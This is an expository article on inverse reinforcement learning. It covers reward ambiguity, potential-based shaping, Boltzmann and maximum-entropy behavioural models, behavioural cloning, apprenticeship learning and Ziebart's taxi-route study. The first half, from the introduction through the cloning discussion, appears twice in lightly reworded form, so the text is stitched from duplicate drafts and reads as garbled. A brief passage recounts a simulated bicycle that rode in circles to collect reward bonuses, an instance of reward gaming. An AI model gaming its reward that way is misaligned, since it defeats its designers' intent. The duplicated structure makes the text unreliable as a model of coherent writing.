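# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations: GAIL, VICE and the assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator

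## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and a learning program finds by trial and error a way of acting that collects a high total score. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard for most of what people do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weight of each factor. They could still show somebody how to drive, and IRL starts from such demonstrations.

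The problem is also called "inverse optimal control", an older term used in *An Invitation to Imitation*, a set of notes on the subject. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices call their version "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026) find in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at much the same formulas.

Since 2016, the most used methods have trained a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour, or examples of a finished task, from the learner's own attempts, and have used the classifier's output as the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and variational inverse control with events (VICE) both work this way. Demonstrations show only what people did, and people do not always act in ways that serve their goals, a problem older than these methods. To infer the goal from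 the behaviour, a learner must assume something about how well the demonstrator acts, usually that they act optimally or nearly so.

### A robot in two rooms

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

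A robot is in a flat with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. At each step it can stay or move to the other room, and both actions always work. It starts in the hall, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and it earns 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the hall. The optimal policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there, which gives a return of $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$.

The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, again with later steps discounted:

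$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

For the robot's policy, "in the hall, move" has an occupancy of 1, "in the kitchen, stay" has 9, and the other two pairs have 0. Multiplying each pair's occupancy by its reward and summing the results gives the expected return, which is again 9. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function defined on states and actions. Much of adversarial imitation relies on this fact.

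### The inverse problem and its many answers

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses and a model of its environment. This formulation already assumes that the agent is optimising something. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs) and worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

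Let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state, and let the reward depend on the state alone. Write $P_{a_1}$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under those actions and $P_a$ for the matrix under some alternative. The value of a state, meaning the expected return from there on, is $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ under the demonstrator's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when

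$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

in every state and for every alternative action $a$. In words: no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the rule that an optimal action must have the highest expected return. The present state's reward drops out of the comparison, because the demonstrator collects it whichever action follows.

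In the two-room flat, the kitchen's value is $10R(\text{kitchen})$ and the hall's is $R(\text{hall}) + 9R(\text{kitchen})$, so the condition reduces to $R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{hall})$. That is all an observer can learn from watching an optimal robot here, however long the recording. Rewards of 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen fit, as do −50 and 3, or 0 for both. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) note in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that $R = 0$ always satisfies the condition but is useless, since it makes every policy optimal.

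Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no decision. But suppose there is a third room, a study, which the robot could have entered at any time and never did. The condition now also requires $R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{study})$, but it sets no lower limit on $R(\text{study})$. If somebody locks the kitchen, the learner has to choose between the hall and the study, and the recording doesn't show which has the higher reward.

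Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, Ng and Russell added a criterion for choosing among them. Their linear programme maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty $\lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$ on the size of the reward. It also caps the magnitude of the reward in each state at $R_{max}$. In the two-room flat, with a cap of 1 and $\lambda$ below 2, the programme returns 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall. With $\lambda$ above 2, it returns zero for both. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases and only the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ differs, which shows how much of a learned reward can come from the method.

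A learner often has to estimate the transition probabilities, and a reward that makes the demonstrated policy optimal under those estimates may not do so in the real environment. More data can solve this problem. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, puts the demonstrator's action ahead of every alternative by at least $\beta$. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, they prove that on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nk)$ samples are enough for their algorithm to return, with high probability, a reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal in the real environment. Many rewards meet this condition, so the one returned may not be the demonstrator's own.

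There is a more treacherous ambiguity than scale. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can pick any function $\Phi$ on states, called a potential, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. The reason is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ of each step cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next, and what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. Give the hall a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 10. Entering the kitchen now pays 9, staying there pays 0, and leaving it costs 9. The robot still goes to the kitchen and stays, still for a return of 9. Yet a person reading the two reward functions would describe two different robots, one that likes being in the kitchen and one that likes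 arriving there.

Bonuses that do not come from a potential can change behaviour badly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential, the loss on the way back cancels the gain on the way out, so circling earns no net bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based additions are the only ones that preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Somebody who knows the environment's transition probabilities can alter the reward in more ways, because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best in each state, not how much worse the others are.

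### Why behaviour needs a model

All of this assumed that the robot was good at getting what it wanted. Without that assumption, the recording doesn't even show which room the robot prefers. A robot that prefers the kitchen and always chooses correctly leaves the same recording as a robot that prefers the hall and always chooses wrongly, and more observations of the same kind can't distinguish them. A learner therefore needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how the demonstrator's reward function produces the demonstrator's actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists three such models that most IRL algorithms use.

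| Behavioural model | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|
| Optimality | follows a policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | follows a policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$ |

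Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimality. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ is the weight on it.

A Boltzmann-rational robot in the two-room flat sometimes makes mistakes, and an observer can learn from how often it makes them. In the hall, $Q^*$ is 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying, so with $\beta = 1$ the robot moves about 71 per cent of the time and stays the other 29. An observer who knows $\beta$ can infer from these frequencies that the rooms' rewards differ by about 1, whereas under the optimality model the observer could infer only the sign of the difference. The observer can also rule out the zero reward, which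 would make the robot choose both actions equally often. If $\beta$ is actually 2, however, the same frequencies imply a difference of about a half. The observer still can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, because shaping lowers $Q^*(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The entropy model leads to a similar exponential formula, but the action values differ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, while a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator takes its own later randomness into account. In the two-room flat the two models give identical policies, because both rooms offer the same next moves. They differ on something like a path along a cliff, which the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator values less because it expects to make mistakes along the way. The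 original form of maximum-entropy inference assigns probabilities to whole trajectories.

Rawat and Rust describe how economists explain the randomness in a person's choices. The person knows things that the researcher does not, so a choice that is best given those hidden facts looks random to the researcher. With the right distribution of hidden facts, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. A driver who leaves the fast road one day in ten may be careless or may have heard about roadworks, and the formula fits both cases. The difference matters a good deal if the learner's next step is to correct the driver's apparent errors.

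Skalse and Abate think, probably rightly, that all three models describe people inaccurately. They cite work that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions, and they doubt that anyone could write a fully correct model outside narrow domains. The difference between the assumed model and how the demonstrator actually acts is called misspecification, and there are theorems about how much of it a learner can tolerate.

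### Copying a demonstrator and learning what the demonstrator wants

The harm a wrong model does depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes. One is imitation, where the engineer wants a policy that does what the demonstrator did, and the reward need not match the demonstrator's real aims. The other is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Rawat and Rust give a Danish example of the second, in which Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences to predict what would happen if the government cut its very high tax on new cars. Denmark had little history of lower taxes to copy from, so the prediction had to rely on the estimated preferences.

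Behavioural cloning is a simpler method when the goal is only imitation. It treats the recording as labelled examples, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and fits a classifier to them. It involves no reward and, as Rawat and Rust point out, no assumption that the actions were optimal. Its weakness is that errors compound. The recording covers only the states that the demonstrator reached, so one wrong action can put the clone in a state where it has no examples to follow and errs again. If a clone goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps in 100 is about 37, compared with 1 if it recovered immediately after each error.

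Abbeel and Ng ran a crude version of the comparison on a 128-by-128 grid where 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Their "mimic the expert" program took the demonstrator's action in any state it had seen and a random action elsewhere. To come near the demonstrator's score, it needed far more demonstrations than the program that learned a reward. A modern network would guess better than at random in a new state, so the size of that gap is no guide to cloning today, but a cloned policy still has to guess in states missing from the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018) stress a second advantage of rewards in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in its transitions, can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward as good as before, though I think the locked kitchen example is a reason for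 caution.

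## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and a learning program finds by trial and error a way of acting that collects a high total score. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard to write for most of what people do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get. They could still show somebody how to drive, and IRL starts from such demonstrations.

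The problem is also known by an older name, "inverse optimal control", which the notes *An Invitation to Imitation* use. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices call their version "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) finds that the two fields have arrived at much the same formulas.

Since 2016, the most used methods have trained a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour, or examples of a finished task, from the learner's own attempts, and have used the classifier's output as the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and variational inverse control with events (VICE) both work this way. An older problem in learning from demonstrations is that people do not always do what serves their goals. To infer a demonstrator's goal from a recording of what they did, a learner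 must therefore assume something about how well they act, and the usual assumption is that they act optimally or nearly so.

### A robot in two rooms

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

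Suppose a robot is in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other room, and both actions always succeed. It starts in the hall and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the hall. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there, which gives a return of $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$.

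The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, again with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

For the robot's policy, "in the hall, move" has an occupancy of 1, "in the kitchen, stay" has 9, and the other two state-action pairs have 0. The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward, which is again 9. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function that scores states and actions, a fact that much of adversarial imitation relies on.

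### The inverse problem and its many answers

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) posed the general problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses and a model of its environment. This formulation assumes that the agent is optimising something. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) applied the problem to MDPs and worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

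Let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state, and let the reward depend on the state alone. Write $P_{a_1}$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under those actions and $P_a$ for the matrix under some alternative. The value of a state, meaning the expected return from there on, is $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ under the demonstrator's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when

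$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

in every state and for every alternative action $a$. In words: no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the rule that an optimal action must have the highest expected return. The present state's reward drops out of the comparison, because the demonstrator collects it whichever action follows.

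In the two-room flat, the kitchen's value is $10R(\text{kitchen})$ and the hall's is $R(\text{hall}) + 9R(\text{kitchen})$, so the condition simplifies to $R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{hall})$. An observer watching an optimal robot here can learn nothing more, however long the recording. Rewards of 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen fit, as do −50 and 3, or 0 for both. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) note in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that $R = 0$ always satisfies the condition but is useless, since it makes every other policy optimal as well.

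Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no decision. But ambiguity can matter if there is a third room, a study, which the robot could have entered at any time and never did. The condition then also requires $R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{study})$, but it puts no lower limit on $R(\text{study})$. If somebody locks the kitchen, the learner has to choose between the hall and the study, and the recording doesn't show which has the higher reward.

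Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell added a criterion for choosing among them. Their linear programme maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty $\lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$ on the size of the reward. No single reward may exceed $R_{max}$ in size. In the two-room flat, with a cap of 1 and $\lambda$ below 2, the programme returns 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall. With $\lambda$ above 2, it returns zero for both. The robot's behaviour was the same in both cases and only the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ differed, which shows how much of a learned reward can come from the method.

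A learner often has to estimate the transition probabilities, and a reward that makes the demonstrated policy optimal under the estimates may not do so in the real environment. More data reduces this risk. Komanduru and Honorio consider the case where some reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, makes the demonstrator's action better than every alternative by at least $\beta$. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, they prove that on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nk)$ samples are enough for their algorithm to return, with high probability, a reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. This reward may differ from the demonstrator's own, because many rewards make the same policy optimal.

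There is a more treacherous ambiguity than scale. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can pick any function $\Phi$ on states, called a potential, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. The reason is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ of each step cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next, and what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. Give the hall a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 10. Entering the kitchen now pays 9, staying there pays 0, and leaving it costs 9. The robot still goes to the kitchen and stays, still for a return of 9. Yet a person reading the two reward functions would describe two different robots, one that likes being in the kitchen and one that likes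 arriving there.

Bonuses that do not come from a potential can change behaviour badly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential, the loss from riding away cancels the gain from riding towards the goal, so circling no longer earns a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based additions are the only ones safe in every environment. Someone who knows the environment's transition probabilities can safely alter the reward in more ways, because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best in each state, not by how much the others fall short.

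### Why behaviour needs a model

The inferences so far assumed that the robot was good at getting what it wanted. Without that assumption, the recording doesn't even show which room the robot prefers, because a robot that prefers the kitchen and always chooses correctly leaves the same recording as one that prefers the hall and always chooses wrongly. More observations of the same kind can't distinguish them. A learner therefore needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule by which the demonstrator's reward function produces the demonstrator's actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three that most IRL algorithms use.

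| Behavioural model | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|
| Optimality | follows a policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | follows a policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$ |

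Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the margin above) sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches optimality. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ is the weight on it.

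A Boltzmann-rational robot in the two-room flat makes mistakes, and their frequency gives information about the reward. In the hall, $Q^*$ is 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying, so with $\beta = 1$ the robot moves about 71 per cent of the time and stays the other 29. An observer who knows $\beta$ can infer from these frequencies that the rooms' rewards differ by about 1, whereas the optimality model gave only the sign of the difference. If $\beta$ were actually 2, the same frequencies would mean a difference of a half. The observer can also rule out the zero reward, which would make the robot choose each action equally often. The observer still cannot detect potential shaping, because it lowers $Q^*(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

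The entropy model leads to a similar exponential formula, but a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator takes its own later randomness into account when it values an action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator assumes it will act perfectly from the next step on. In the two-room flat the two models give identical policies (with $\beta = 1/\alpha$), because both rooms offer the same next moves. They differ on a path along a cliff, which the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator values less because a later random step could take it over the edge. Maximum-entropy inference in its original form assigns probabilities to whole trajectories.

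Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute the randomness to facts that the person choosing sees and the researcher does not. A choice that is best given those hidden facts looks random to the researcher. With the right distribution of hidden facts, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. So a driver who leaves the fast road one day in ten may be careless or may have heard about roadworks, and the formula fits both explanations. The difference matters a good deal if the learner's next step is to correct the driver's "errors".

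Skalse and Abate think all three models are wrong about people, and they are probably right. They cite work that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions, and they doubt that anyone could write a fully correct model outside narrow domains. Misspecification is the difference between the assumed model and how the demonstrator actually behaves, and there are theorems about how much of it a learner can tolerate.

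### Copying a demonstrator and learning what the demonstrator wants

How much a wrong model matters depends on why the reward is being inferred. Skalse and Abate distinguish two motives. One is imitation, where the engineer wants a policy that does what the demonstrator did. The reward is only a means to that policy, so it need not match the demonstrator's real aims. The other motive is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Rawat and Rust give an example of the second from Denmark, where Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences to predict what would happen if the government cut its very high tax on new cars. Denmark had little history of lower taxes to copy from, so the prediction had to rely on those preferences.

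For imitation alone, behavioural cloning is simpler. It treats the recording as labelled examples and fits a classifier that predicts actions from states. It involves no reward and, as Rawat and Rust point out, no assumption that the actions were optimal. Its weakness is that errors compound. The recording covers only the states that the demonstrator reached, so one wrong action can put the clone in a state for which it has no examples, where it errs again. Suppose a clone goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers once it has. Over 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps is about 37, compared with one if it recovered immediately from each error.

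Abbeel and Ng ran a crude version of the comparison on a 128-by-128 grid where 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Their "mimic the expert" program took the demonstrator's action in any state it had seen and a random action elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations to approach the demonstrator's score than the program that learned a reward. A modern network would do better than a random guess in a new state, so the size of that gap doesn't indicate how well cloning would perform today, though its cause remains. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) stresses a second advantage of rewards, which is that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless but leave the reward as good as before. However, as the locked kitchen example shows, a reward carries over only to the extent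 that the demonstrations determined it.

Abbeel and Ng's own method learns a reward but uses it only to copy the demonstrator. They describe each state by features $\phi(s)$, such as the lane the car is in, and suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$ is the policy's expected discounted feature totals. If the learner's totals are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the weights are. To get the totals this close, the algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it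 to the list. It stops when the margin falls below $\epsilon$, and the designer picks a policy from the list or lets the program mix several. With one feature for every state-action pair, $\mu(\pi)$ is the occupancy measure.

Abbeel and Ng's proof does not need an optimal demonstrator. They assume a demonstrator who is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and guarantee that the learner's return will be close to the demonstrator's. The learner may therefore inherit the suboptimality gap, which is the reward the best policy would earn minus the reward the demonstrator earns. In imitation, this is the only harm a suboptimal demonstrator does.

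Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that a recording can be enough to copy a driver's behaviour but not to infer what the driver wanted. A demonstrator drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In one style he kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The demonstration spent 6.0 per cent of the time in collision and the copy 5.4 per cent, but the weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.0094, even though he was supposed to be indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the algorithm recovers the correct weights. In the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as he could, and collisions received a weight of 0.234, which was correct because he intended them. If a clumsy driver had hit the same cars by accident, the feature totals would have been the same, and the algorithm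 would have returned the same weight. The resulting policy would drive about as badly as the clumsy driver, but the weight would have the wrong sign for what that driver wanted, and a learner with better control of the car would use it to hit more cars.

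## Maximum-entropy inference and the routes of taxi drivers

When a demonstrator is not optimal, Abbeel and Ng's learner usually has to mix several policies to match the demonstrated feature totals, and many mixtures match them equally well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the method has no rule for choosing among these mixtures, and supplied one. Their practical goal was to learn drivers' road preferences from the GPS traces of taxis. Nobody drives the best route every time, so they wanted a model that gives an imperfect route a low probability instead of ruling it out.

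Their rule is the principle of maximum entropy, from Jaynes (1957). It selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, that agrees with the data. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without evidence from the data.

### From feature counts to probabilities

Take first a world in which every action has a certain result, such as a road network where a given left turn always leads into the same street. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature counts of a trajectory $\tau$, for instance its miles of motorway and its number of left turns, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average of these counts over the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues look for the distribution $P$ over trajectories that maximises

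$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \tilde\phi, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint: a vector $w$ for the feature counts and a number $\lambda$ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot\phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

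$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

The exponent has the same form as Abbeel and Ng's reward, so the multipliers can serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

It remains to find the weights. The average log probability of the demonstrations is $L(w) = w\cdot\tilde\phi - \log Z(w)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own expected feature count, so

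$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde\phi - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\,\phi(\tau),$$

the demonstrated counts minus the expected ones. If the drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. $L$ has no local peaks where the search could get stuck. At the top the two sets of counts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's return still holds.

Suppose drivers can get across town by route A or route B, and they take A on 70 per cent of trips. Use a single feature that equals 1 on route A and 0 on route B. With a weight of 0 the model predicts an even split, so the gradient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A step of that size raises the weight to 0.2 and the predicted share of A to 55 per cent, which leaves a gradient of 0.15. The steps shrink until the weight reaches

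$$R(A) - R(B) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The drivers' own inconsistency sets the scale of the reward. A difference of 0.85 means that drivers take route A on 70 per cent of trips. If every driver took A every time, the weight would grow without limit.

### The planning problem in each round

A program can list every trajectory when there are only two routes. On a real map, the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts without listing them. One round of their algorithm works as follows.

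1. Use the current weights to give each state a reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$.
2. Work backwards from the end of the trip. Set $Z_s = 1$ at the start of the recursion, then repeat $Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{w\cdot\phi(s)} Z_{s'}$ and $Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}$ a large fixed number of times. $Z_s$ collects the exponentiated rewards of all the ways onward from $s$.
3. Divide to get a policy, $P(a\mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.
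4. Work forwards from the starting state, applying this policy and the transition probabilities, to find how likely each state is at each time step.
5. Add up these probabilities over time to get expected visits, and multiply by the features to get expected feature counts.
6. Subtract them from the demonstrated counts, move the weights in the direction of the difference, and begin the next round.

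Step 2 is a planning problem. An ordinary planner computes a state's value as the maximum over the available actions. Here the value $V(s) = \log Z_s$ is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a little above the maximum. For two actions worth 9 and 8.1, it is about 9.34. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the corresponding step of the later causal version "soft value iteration". The learner has to solve this problem again after every change to the weights, which requires the transition probabilities and a complete list of states. Guided cost learning and the adversarial methods avoid the full computation by using samples.

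Snoswell, Singh and Ye found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the published algorithm also has a flaw, because it only approximates the expected visits. Ziebart confirmed this to them, and they found that most online implementations had copied the approximation. Their exact version also accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and it recovered rewards better in their experiments.

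### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each transition between segments at an intersection. The destination is a state where costs stop accumulating. Trips have different destinations but share one set of weights, so the program could pool data from all the trips.

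The researchers fitted the traces to the map, which gave them about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, then trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. The discarded trips presumably included some of the worst driving in the sample, so the demonstrations the model learned from were somewhat better than the 25 drivers' actual driving.

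The model described a path by 22 numbers: the miles on each type of road, in each speed band and on each number of lanes, plus counts of straight crossings, left turns, right turns, hard left turns and hard right turns. To save time, the program compared each demonstrated path only with a fixed class of reasonably good alternatives.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the maximum-entropy model with three others. Every model had to predict the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The first competitor predicted the fastest route, with no learning. The second, maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), looks for a reward under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin. It has difficulty when an imperfect demonstration is not the best path under any sensible reward. The third was the Boltzmann-rational model, which they tested using both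 its most probable path and the path with the highest learned reward.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
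| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

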